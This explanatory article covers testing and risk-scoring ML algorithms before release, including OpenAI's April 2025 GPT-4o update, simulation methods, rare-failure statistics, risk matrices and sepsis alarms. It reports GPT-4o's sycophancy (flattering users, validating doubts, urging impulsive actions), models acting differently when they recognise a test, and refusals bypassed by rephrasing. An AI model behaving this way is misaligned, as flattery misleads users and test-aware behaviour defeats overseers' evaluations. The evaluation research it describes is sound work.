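# Simulating and risk-scoring machine-learning algorithms before deployment: methods and limits

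## What simulating and scoring an algorithm before release means

A machine-learning algorithm is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data, so its makers cannot tell from the code how it will act. To find out before release, they can simulate its use by running it in an imitation of the conditions it will meet. Risk-scoring turns the results into a number or grade for how often the algorithm is likely to fail, or how badly. Hospitals, trading firms, carmakers and AI companies all do some version of this, and all of them must infer from the imitation how the algorithm will behave in real use. That inference can be wrong even at a company that tests a great deal, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with an update to GPT‑4o, one of the language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) behind its chatbot ChatGPT.

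### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with almost anything they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter notice OpenAI published around the same time.

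OpenAI had tested this model in several ways. Offline evaluations ran it on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and chat, and also covered personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a practice the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a live trial in which a small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The company then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

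The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process. The company released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and has since said that this was the wrong decision.

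OpenAI's May 2 account gave too little attention to the overlap between how the model was trained and how it was tested. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped to tip the model towards agreeing with people. The A/B test then judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on that measure. The company had also tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial, but the trouble seems to have come from combining them.

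The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that is less forgiving of OpenAI than the company's own account. According to the Times, a version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI's implies that testers sensed a problem they could not name, while the Times reports that staff named it and were overruled. In both accounts, the people with concerns had no measurement of sycophancy to set against the A/B results.

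The episode has the same basic parts as any test of an algorithm before release. The *candidate* is the algorithm or model version being considered for release, here the updated GPT‑4o. The *operating environment* is the real users, data, places and other systems that the candidate will work with after release. For ChatGPT, this included people seeking deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI admits was not a primary focus at the time. A *risk score* is a number or grade, produced before release, for how likely or how bad the candidate's failures will be. OpenAI had many scores for GPT‑4o, but none for the failure that occurred. The *release decision* is the choice to launch the candidate, change it or hold it back, and the scores are only one input.

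OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and introduce an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to try a model early. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the then-latest GPT‑4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052 (lower is better), a drop of 64 percent. In early live trials, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. The offline score was right about the direction of the change and close on its size. However, this is a single comparison, and the two scales need not match, because OpenAI had picked offline messages that tended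 to draw out bad replies. Later that year, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress, and added further sets of test conversations.

### Four ways to simulate

In an A/B test, real people use the candidate algorithm and are affected if it fails. Simulation is an attempt to learn much the same thing without having people use the candidate. Simulation methods differ mainly in how much of the situation comes from records and how much somebody has to invent.

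The simplest method is *replay*, which runs the candidate on recorded situations to see what it would have done. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a version for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps using software tools. For example, if an agent has investigated a database fault and every tool result it received was recorded, engineers can give a new model the same results, let it reason afresh, and compare the two investigations step by step, including the verdicts. OpenAI now does something similar with chats, having the candidate write the next reply in a recorded conversation (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Replay's great strength is that its inputs are real. But if the new model would have done something different, such as querying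 another server, the record contains no result for that query. Replay is therefore mostly *open-loop* testing, in which the tester compares the candidate's outputs with a record, rather than *closed-loop* testing, in which the outputs change what happens next.

When records include outcomes as well as situations, analysts can reweight them to estimate how well a candidate algorithm would have done. Suppose a shop's old program randomly showed offer A to 90 percent of visitors and offer B to 10 percent, and the candidate would show B to everyone. The analyst drops the A visits and counts each B visit ten times, so only about a hundred of every thousand logged visits inform the estimate. In general, the analyst weights each outcome by the candidate's probability of taking the logged action divided by the old program's probability of taking it, then averages the weighted outcomes. This is *off-policy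 evaluation*, which *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes as estimating how effective a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would be from data logged under a different one. The estimate is unbiased as long as the old program had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. If the shop's old program had never shown B, its records would contain no visits that could be used to evaluate the candidate. The estimate's variance grows with the weights, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains, so analysts often cap the weights and accept some bias.

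When recorded data is not enough, engineers can simulate the environment. CSIRO's *System-Level RAI Simulation*, a guide for software architects from Australia's national science agency, recommends building a model that mimics how an AI system might behave and using it to assess the consequences before deployment. Its examples are driving simulators such as NVIDIA's DRIVE Sim. In these simulators, the candidate algorithm's actions can affect what happens next. If it brakes, the simulated car behind it responds. Testers can also stage a child running into the road a thousand times without endangering anyone. But someone has to decide how the simulated car responds, and CSIRO lists limited accuracy as a drawback for this reason. It adds that a simulator built for one use is often hard to adapt to another. *Simulator fidelity* usually means how closely the simulated environment responds as the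 real one would.

An old transcript can't show how a customer would respond to a customer-service agent's new replies, so developers have another language model play the customer and have software make up the results of the agent's tools. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe how the bank Nubank does this for the agent that handles card requests in Brazil. The software plans a range of problems and conversational styles, then invents customers to match. Each simulated customer writes to the agent and responds to its replies. If the agent tries to look something up, the simulator intercepts the request and returns an invented result, which has to stay consistent for the rest of the conversation. Nubank's team runs the current agent and the candidate through the same set-up. A *grader*, a person or model that labels each output as a failure or not, then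 marks every conversation. Candidates that meet a criterion set in advance become eligible for a live A/B test.

Nubank checked its simulations against real use in two ways. For four versions of the agent that customers had already used, the team compared 250 simulated conversations per version with 1,000 real ones. The versions' simulated and real failure scores correlated highly, though a correlation across only four versions is weak evidence. The second check is more persuasive. The team chose a new model after more than 16,000 simulated conversations, and in a live A/B test it raised the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points. The screening therefore passed at least one very good candidate. It is harder to know how many good ones it rejected, because rejected candidates are not tested with real customers.

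The choice of model to play the customer also matters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which an agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points when the researchers swapped one simulated customer for another. Nubank's method avoids part of this problem by testing two versions of an agent with the same simulated customers, so a bias that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the comparison. That bias would still seriously mislead anyone who used either score as a forecast.

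### What must hold for a test score to carry over

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) writes that any inference from a test to performance after release requires enough data, test inputs that represent real ones, and success that extends beyond the particular items in the test. Kaur discusses red-team evaluations, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output from a model, but the requirements are general, and Kaur compares them with those for medical trials.

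The rarer a failure is, the more test data is needed to detect it. AdvBench, a public set of adversarial prompts, has 520 items. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, it has a 0.5 percent chance of passing 520 independent prompts without a failure. If it gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand, the chance is 59.4 percent. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against common failures but not against rare ones. The evidence is somewhat weaker still because test prompts tend to come in families of paraphrases, and a near-copy adds less information than a new prompt. If AdvBench had 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, the standard correction would reduce its 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones, or 29 percent.

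A larger test doesn't help if it contains the wrong inputs. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Some difference is expected, because the real queries came from ordinary use and prompts that imitate attackers should differ from those. The benchmark prompts may resemble what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. The comparison does show that these benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will run into a failure. A clean result on one mix of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another unless someone can justify the link between the two.

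The hardest requirement to check is that success extends beyond the test items. A model can learn to refuse a particular wording of a harmful request without learning to avoid the harm itself, so rephrasing the request, for example in the past tense, may be enough to get an answer. OpenAI acknowledged the general point in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) days after publication, which says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

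The list of three requirements looks incomplete when applied to the GPT‑4o update. The A/B test used real users' messages, and it is hard to get more representative inputs in a short trial. The test still missed the problem because it counted approval. Kaur does observe that the scoring rule defines which event gets counted, and therefore the failure rate, but the three requirements take the rule as given. Someone first has to choose a rule that scores the right thing, which is hard to do for a failure that nobody has thought of yet.

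### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the wider problem the "evaluation gap". Performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. This claim is about general-purpose AI, models like GPT‑4o that can do many kinds of task, and is based on three limitations of current tests.

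Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. On a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut. A model can also score well and still behave badly. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. This result, from a controlled experiment, closely resembles what happened with GPT‑4o. People also use general-purpose systems in so many ways that no test designer can foresee every kind of failure.

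"Does not reliably predict" is a weaker claim than "does not predict", and people sometimes confuse the two. Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and the arithmetic supports Kaur for failures as common as one in a hundred. Nubank used simulated customers to help pick an agent that then did better with real ones. A score can evidently be useful for one kind of failure and nearly useless for another, and the only way to find out which is to compare it with what happened after release.

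Test results can differ from a model's behaviour after release for several reasons. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the test and those after release, as when a hospital checks an alarm on one year's patients and then uses it on the next year's. An unrealistic simulator can also inflate a candidate's score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 real people play the customer in a standard test, and found that simulated customers were so cooperative that they inflated the agent's success rate. When many candidates are compared, the one with the best score out of a hundred probably owes some of that score to luck. The release can also change how people use a model, because users who discover what it can do start asking it for different things. Tests can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model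 behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations and so will probably not turn up in a million simulated ones. If such a failure is also severe, risk analysts call it a *tail risk*. Grader error puts wrong labels into the score, and when OpenAI had people check the model that graded GPT‑5's factual claims, the people and the model agreed 75 percent of the time. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is called *evaluation awareness*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that this could invalidate the relationship between evaluation and deployment altogether.

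## How risk is put into a number and how a forecast is checked

Suppose a company is choosing between two candidate algorithms for the same task. Candidate A fails once in 1,000 uses, and each failure causes a loss of 1. Candidate B fails once in 100,000 uses, and each failure causes a loss of 100. The unit could be dollars, hours of lost work or injuries. Which is riskier depends on how the company measures risk, and the common measures give different answers. In the table, p is the probability of failure per use, L is the loss from a failure, and n is the number of uses.

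| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | p | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected loss per use | p × L | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| Standard deviation of total loss over 10,000 uses | L × √(n p (1 − p)) | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| Worst case | largest possible loss | 1 | 100 |
| Value at risk, worst 1 in 10,000 | smallest loss that at most 1 use in 10,000 exceeds | 1 | 0 |
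| Conditional value at risk, worst 1 in 10,000 | mean loss in the worst 1 in 10,000 uses | 1 | 10 |

### Same expected loss, different risks

The failure rate is the easiest of these to estimate, but it leaves out how bad the failures are. By this measure, B is a hundred times safer than A. *Expected loss* accounts for severity by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. A and B both have an expected loss of 0.001 per use. A company that refunds customers for failures and makes millions of sales has little reason to use another measure, because its average loss per sale will be close to the expected loss with either candidate.

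Over 10,000 uses, A and B both have an expected total loss of 10. A's actual loss will probably be close to that, from about ten small failures. B will usually cause no loss, but about one time in ten it will cause a loss of 100 or more. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every use goes well. This formula assumes that uses fail independently, so it doesn't work for a fault that hits every user on the same day. With enough uses, even rare failures happen often. If each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 had used B once a week, B would have failed about 5,000 times a week.

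The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, describes how far the total is likely to be from its average. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) argue in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* that when a lot of money or public well-being is at stake, a guarantee about the mean may not be enough. A doctor, for instance, would want to know that a treatment's results don't vary wildly between patients. Traders use the standard deviation in the Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's average return with how much the return varies. But the standard deviation is an odd measure of risk, because it counts a surprisingly good result the same way as a surprisingly bad one.

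The worst case is the largest possible loss, however unlikely, so B would score 100 even if it failed once in a century. Testers who report a "worst case" usually mean the worst result they saw, which can only get worse as the test gets longer.

Finance uses two measures that fall between the average and the worst case. *Value at risk* is the smallest loss that a candidate exceeds in no more than a chosen small fraction of cases, such as 1 in 10,000. A fails more often than that, so its value at risk is 1. B fails less often, so its value at risk is 0, and a firm relying on this number would conclude that B was harmless.

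*Conditional value at risk* is the mean loss over a chosen worst fraction of uses. Suppose each candidate is used 100,000 times and the chosen fraction is the ten worst uses. A fails about 100 times, so its ten worst uses are all failures with a loss of 1, and their mean loss is 1. B fails about once, so its ten worst uses include one loss of 100 and nine of zero, and their mean loss is 10. When all of a candidate's failures cause the same loss, as here, the formula reduces to L × min(1, p/α), where α is the chosen fraction. Other names for the measure include expected shortfall, average value at risk and expected tail loss (Open Risk Manual, *Expected Shortfall*).

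Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, recommend the measure because it accounts for dangers beyond value at risk and because it is "coherent". Coherence requires, among other conditions, that the risk of a pool not exceed the sum of the risks in it. Value at risk can break that condition. For example, one use of B has a value at risk of 0 at the 1-in-10,000 level, so the separate values for twenty uses sum to 0. But twenty uses together have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a failure, which puts the value at risk of the pool at 100.

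Conditional value at risk still depends on the fraction chosen. A and B both score 1 at the worst 1 in 1,000, and they also tie at any larger fraction. At the worst 1 in 100,000, A still scores 1 but B scores 100. A company could therefore make B look no worse than A by choosing a larger fraction, which is a good reason to fix the fraction before seeing any results.

### What a clean test can prove

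So far the rates have been known, but real testers have to estimate them. They run a candidate n times, count k failures and estimate the rate as k/n. If k is zero, the estimate is also zero, which is almost certainly too low. In that case they need an upper *confidence bound*, a rate high enough that a candidate failing at that rate or above would probably have failed at least once during the test.

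A candidate with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a test of n trials produces no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

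To show that a candidate fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 clean trials. For B's rate of 1 in 100,000 they need about 300,000. Even that understates the difficulty, because a candidate whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million. A shorter test tells the company very little about B. In 10,000 trials B will probably not fail at all, and the bound is then 3 in 10,000, thirty times the true rate. (Some researchers try to get round this by extrapolating from the worst results in a smaller test, using extreme-value statistics.)

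The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies from a released OpenAI model. They assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This gives an upper bound of about 2.9 in 100,000 for any one kind, the rate at which it would have at most a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For a single kind of failure that one appearance would reveal, the rule of three gives 0.4 in 100,000, so the more realistic assumptions made the bound nearly seven times weaker.

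Confidence bounds can cover variance as well as failure rates. Chandak and colleagues reweight records from an older program to construct an interval for the variance of a candidate's results before deployment. The interval must contain the true variance with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of error that the analyst accepts. All these bounds account only for chance variation in sampling, so Kaur's warnings about near-copies and unrepresentative prompts still apply.

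A clean test also doesn't show how bad a failure would be. Testers who have never seen B fail cannot measure the loss of 100, so someone has to estimate it by judgement. For many of the risks that worry AI companies and governments, someone has to estimate the probability that way too.

### Matrices and grades

When people have only rough judgements, they often put them in a *risk matrix*, a table with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. It asks them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and accepts almost any format. A company may submit a probability distribution, a matrix with percentages and euros, a matrix entry such as "probability: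 unlikely" and "impact: high", or a single word such as "moderate".

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that standards bodies had encouraged many organisations to adopt risk matrices, although little research had rigorously checked whether they improved decisions. He showed mathematically that matrices can rank risks wrongly. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood as 1 (below 1 in 10,000), 2 (up to 1 in 100) or 3 (anything higher), scores severity as 1 (a loss below 10), 2 (up to 1,000) or 3 (anything higher), and multiplies likelihood by severity. Risk A scores 2 × 1 and risk B scores 1 × 2, so they tie, as they do on expected loss.

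Candidate C fails once in 11,000 uses, with a loss of 900. It also scores 2, though its expected loss is about 80 times that of A or B. Candidate D fails once in 9,000 uses, with a loss of 11. It scores 4, twice as much as C, even though C's expected loss is 67 times D's. This happens because the matrix ignores where a value falls within its category, and C is near the top of both its categories while D is near the bottom of both of its own. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this kind of error risk inversion and repeats an example of Cox's about fuel leaks.

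Errors like this can happen even when likelihood and severity are unrelated, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's proof. They get worse when the most severe failures are also the rarest. Suppose probability and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, and each scale is divided at 0.5. A hazard that is low on both scales is rated "low", and one that is high on only one is rated "medium". If the two scores add up to 0.75 for every hazard, one with probability 0.7 and severity 0.05 is "medium", with an expected loss of 0.035, while one with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is "low", with an expected loss of 0.14. Every "medium" hazard in this example has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one, so a company would rank them more accurately at random.

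According to *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, this pattern is common in terrorism assessments, and analysts are unlikely to know how strong the correlation is. A and B also fit the pattern, since B's failures are rarer and worse than A's.

The best defence of matrices is that they can be used where no failure rates exist. Nobody has a failure rate for a model helping someone to build a weapon, because there is no large set of past attempts to count. A matrix at least makes people state separately how likely they think the harm is and how bad it would be, so a colleague can dispute either judgement. Cox's objection still applies, since the ranking may be wrong and there are no numbers to check it against. That seems tolerable for deciding which risks to study first. Using a matrix to choose between two candidates when their failure rates are available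 is much harder to defend, because the company would be discarding measurements it already had.

Grades have a similar appeal, and they can be based on counts. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops tests for AI systems. Testers send a chatbot prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal content in 12 categories of hazard, and a set of grader models marks each reply as a violation or not. The score is the percentage of violations. A system that scores 0.1 percent or less gets "Excellent". For the other grades, MLCommons divides the system's score by that of a reference system, which is the second-best scorer among small (under 15 billion parameters), fairly open systems. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", up to 1.5 "Good", up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor".

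The grade is intended for someone without technical training who has to answer a question such as "Should I release this system?". It is easy to read, but it is relative to the performance of small open systems, so a chatbot that hasn't changed can fall from "Good" to "Fair" if those systems improve. Every violation also counts the same, however serious it is. If A and B failed on the benchmark's prompts at the rates given above, both would be graded "Excellent", and B's loss of 100 would not affect its grade.

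Grader error is the largest source of uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues have observed, and the resulting range for a system's score can span several grades. They set up the graders to miss as few violations as possible, which causes many false alarms. These also raise the reference system's score, so they partly cancel in the ratio. But the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, so false alarms don't cancel there. If the graders wrongly flagged 1 safe reply in 500, a chatbot that never broke a rule would score 0.2 percent and miss the top grade.

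### Checking whether the order is right

A risk score is a forecast, and once a candidate algorithm is in use, its makers can compare the score with what actually happens. They can check whether the simulation ranked several candidates in the right order (*rank agreement*) or whether its predicted rates matched the real ones (*calibration*). A simulation can have very good rank agreement and very poor calibration.

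Much of the work on rank agreement comes from robotics, where researchers can run the same policy (a program that controls a robot arm) both in a simulator and on a real arm. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) want a simulator in which the better policy scores higher, so that developers can tell whether a change has helped. They say they are not trying to reproduce real success rates.

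The usual measure is the *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 when the points on a graph of simulated against real scores fall on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. With Sᵢ for the simulated score of policy i, Rᵢ for its real score, and bars for averages, the formula is:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²)

Li and colleagues see two drawbacks in relying on Pearson correlation alone. It is lower when the relationship between simulated and real scores is curved, even if the simulator ranks the policies perfectly. It is also unstable when the policies are about equally good. If three policies have true success rates of 80, 79 and 78 percent, a point or two of noise in the real trials can change the correlation drastically.

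*Spearman's rank correlation* deals with the curve by applying the same formula to the ranks instead of the scores. But it counts a swap of two nearly equal policies the same as a swap of a good one and a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. For two policies i and j, the violation V(i, j) is the real gap |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 if it doesn't. For each policy, take its largest violation against any other, and then average over all N policies:

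MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Suppose policies X, Y and Z succeed 80, 75 and 30 percent of the time on a real robot, and three simulators give these results:

| | X | Y | Z | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80% | 75% | 30% | | | |
| Simulator that swaps X and Y | 60% | 65% | 20% | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.033 |
| Simulator that swaps Y and Z | 60% | 20% | 25% | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
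| Simulator that halves every rate | 40% | 37.5% | 15% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping X and Y gives each of them a violation of 0.05 and Z none, for an average of 0.033. Swapping Y and Z gives each of them a violation of 0.45 and X none, for an average of 0.30. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 in both cases, even though a developer would lose 5 points of success by picking Y over X and 45 by picking Z over Y.

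The bottom row has perfect scores on all three measures, even though every rate in it is wrong by a factor of two. A developer who only wants to pick the best policy could still use that simulator, but a factory that needs a success rate of at least 70 percent would wrongly reject X and Y. Overestimating performance would be more dangerous, and a simulator that made every failure look ten times rarer than it is would also get perfect scores.

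MMRV also has a weakness, because it can't exceed the real gap between the best and worst policies. Three policies within 2 percentage points of each other will produce an MMRV of 0.02 or less however bad the simulator is. A low MMRV is good evidence that the simulator is accurate only if the policies differ a lot, so it helps to report the correlation as well. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a system that builds simulated scenes from video, with a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks and five types of policy.

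How well a simulator's ranking of policies matches reality can also depend on the conditions being simulated. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot, using five policies and nine tabletop tasks. One simulator, VLA-Arena, put all five policies in the same order as the real-robot tests when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its rank correlation with those tests was zero when they changed the lighting and other visual conditions. The real order is also uncertain, because each policy had only about 45 real attempts under each kind of change, which gives a standard error of around 7 percentage points.

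The same researchers checked whether the simulators reproduced the policies' weaknesses. For each policy, they scored the most damaging kind of change 1 and the least damaging 0, with the rest in between. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most damage, with an average score of 1.000, followed by new layouts at 0.679. In the VLA-Arena simulator, new layouts scored 1.000 and unfamiliar objects only 0.297, so a developer relying on it would have prioritized layouts over the unfamiliar objects that did more damage on the real robot.

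Running candidates through the same simulator, as Nubank does, cancels only the errors that affect them all equally. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a case where the errors were far from equal. On a task that involved putting an eggplant in a sink, a policy called Open-π₀ did very poorly in Li and colleagues' simulator but very well on the real robot. Two policies may depend on different details that a simulator gets wrong, and a comparison between them is then biased by an unknown amount.

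### Checking whether the rates are right

Williams and colleagues measure forecast accuracy with a *multiplicative error*, the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the predicted failure rate and r₂ the real one. An error of 1 is perfect, and an error of 2 means the forecast was half or double the true rate. They use a ratio because the plain difference between the two rates is not much use when failures are rare. If a company predicts 1 failure in 100,000 uses and gets 20, the difference is only 0.019 percentage points, but the company has twenty times as many failures to deal with as it planned for.

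The ratio is unusable if either count is zero, so Williams and colleagues estimate the failure rate from K failures in N trials as (K + ½)/(N + 1), a correction known as Jeffreys smoothing. This keeps the numbers finite but can introduce errors. If B has no failures in 10,000 trials, its smoothed rate is about 5 in 100,000, which is five times the true rate entirely because of the correction.

Reporting the multiplicative error also guards against reading too much into a correlation. When Williams and colleagues compared predicted and real rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three OpenAI models, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, but one forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The real rates ranged from below 1 to above 100 in 100,000, and over such a wide range a forecaster can get a high correlation just by separating common failures from rare ones.

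Multiplicative error is easy to understand but awkward to use in statistical tests, so for those Williams and colleagues score forecasts by *negative log-likelihood*. This measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is true. For a predicted rate p and K failures in N uses, it is:

NLL = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p))

A lower score is better. The score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true rate. Suppose B is used a million times and fails ten times. A forecast of 1 in 100,000 scores 125.1, one ten times too low scores 139.2, and one ten times too high scores 192.1. Both wrong forecasts have a multiplicative error of 10, but under log-likelihood the overestimate raises the score nearly five times as much as the underestimate. Safety staff would usually want the larger penalty to fall on underestimates, because those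 lead companies to release bad candidates. The penalty for underestimating becomes severe only when a forecast is extremely close to zero, and a forecast of exactly zero gets an infinitely bad score as soon as one failure occurs.

Log-likelihood also gives more weight to common failures. The same tenfold error worsens the score about a hundred times as much for a failure that happens a hundred times as often, so an average over many kinds of failure mostly reflects the common ones. A score of 125.1 has to be compared with another forecast's score to be meaningful. The obvious comparison is a forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one did, which takes no work to produce and can be surprisingly hard to beat.

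Past errors can also inform the next release decision. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things. If a company's forecasts have been too low by as much as a factor of 21, a risk it forecasts at 1 in 100,000 could be as high as about 1 in 5,000. A company that has never compared its forecasts with what happened has to guess how large its margin should be.

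## Sepsis alarms: scores on past records and performance in hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals use the same algorithm to warn staff about sepsis, and researchers at several of them have compared its advertised scores with their own results. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It is hard to recognise early, and about one in three patients who die in hospital have it. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the first version of the algorithm, called the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018 and the second in 2022. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1.

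A sepsis alarm is much easier to test than a chatbot, because it performs one task and doesn't change while in use. Epic can test its alarm open-loop, by replaying the records of past patients and checking whether those who developed sepsis got high scores.

### What the scores mean

About every 15 minutes, the model uses the latest data from a patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to produce a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent chance of sepsis. Each hospital picks a threshold, and any score that reaches it sets off an alarm. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alarm flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis.

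Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but also causes more false alarms. To judge a model without choosing a threshold, researchers plot its sensitivity against its false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an area of 1, and random guessing has an area of 0.5.

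A model with a large area under the curve can still give mostly false alarms. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area and got an area of 0.86, which they call excellent. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of these hospitalisations. At a threshold of 25, the sensitivity was 62 percent, so the alarm flagged about 650 of the hospitalisations with sepsis. The specificity was 87.6 percent, so it also flagged about 3,830 of the 30,902 without sepsis. Only 14.5 percent of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, so there were about six false alarms for every true one.

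The reason is that sepsis is uncommon. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients with sepsis, here 3.3 percent. If it were 30 percent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 68 percent. The area under the curve does not depend on prevalence, so it is a poor guide to how many false alarms a nurse will face.

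### Version 1 and Epic's other tools

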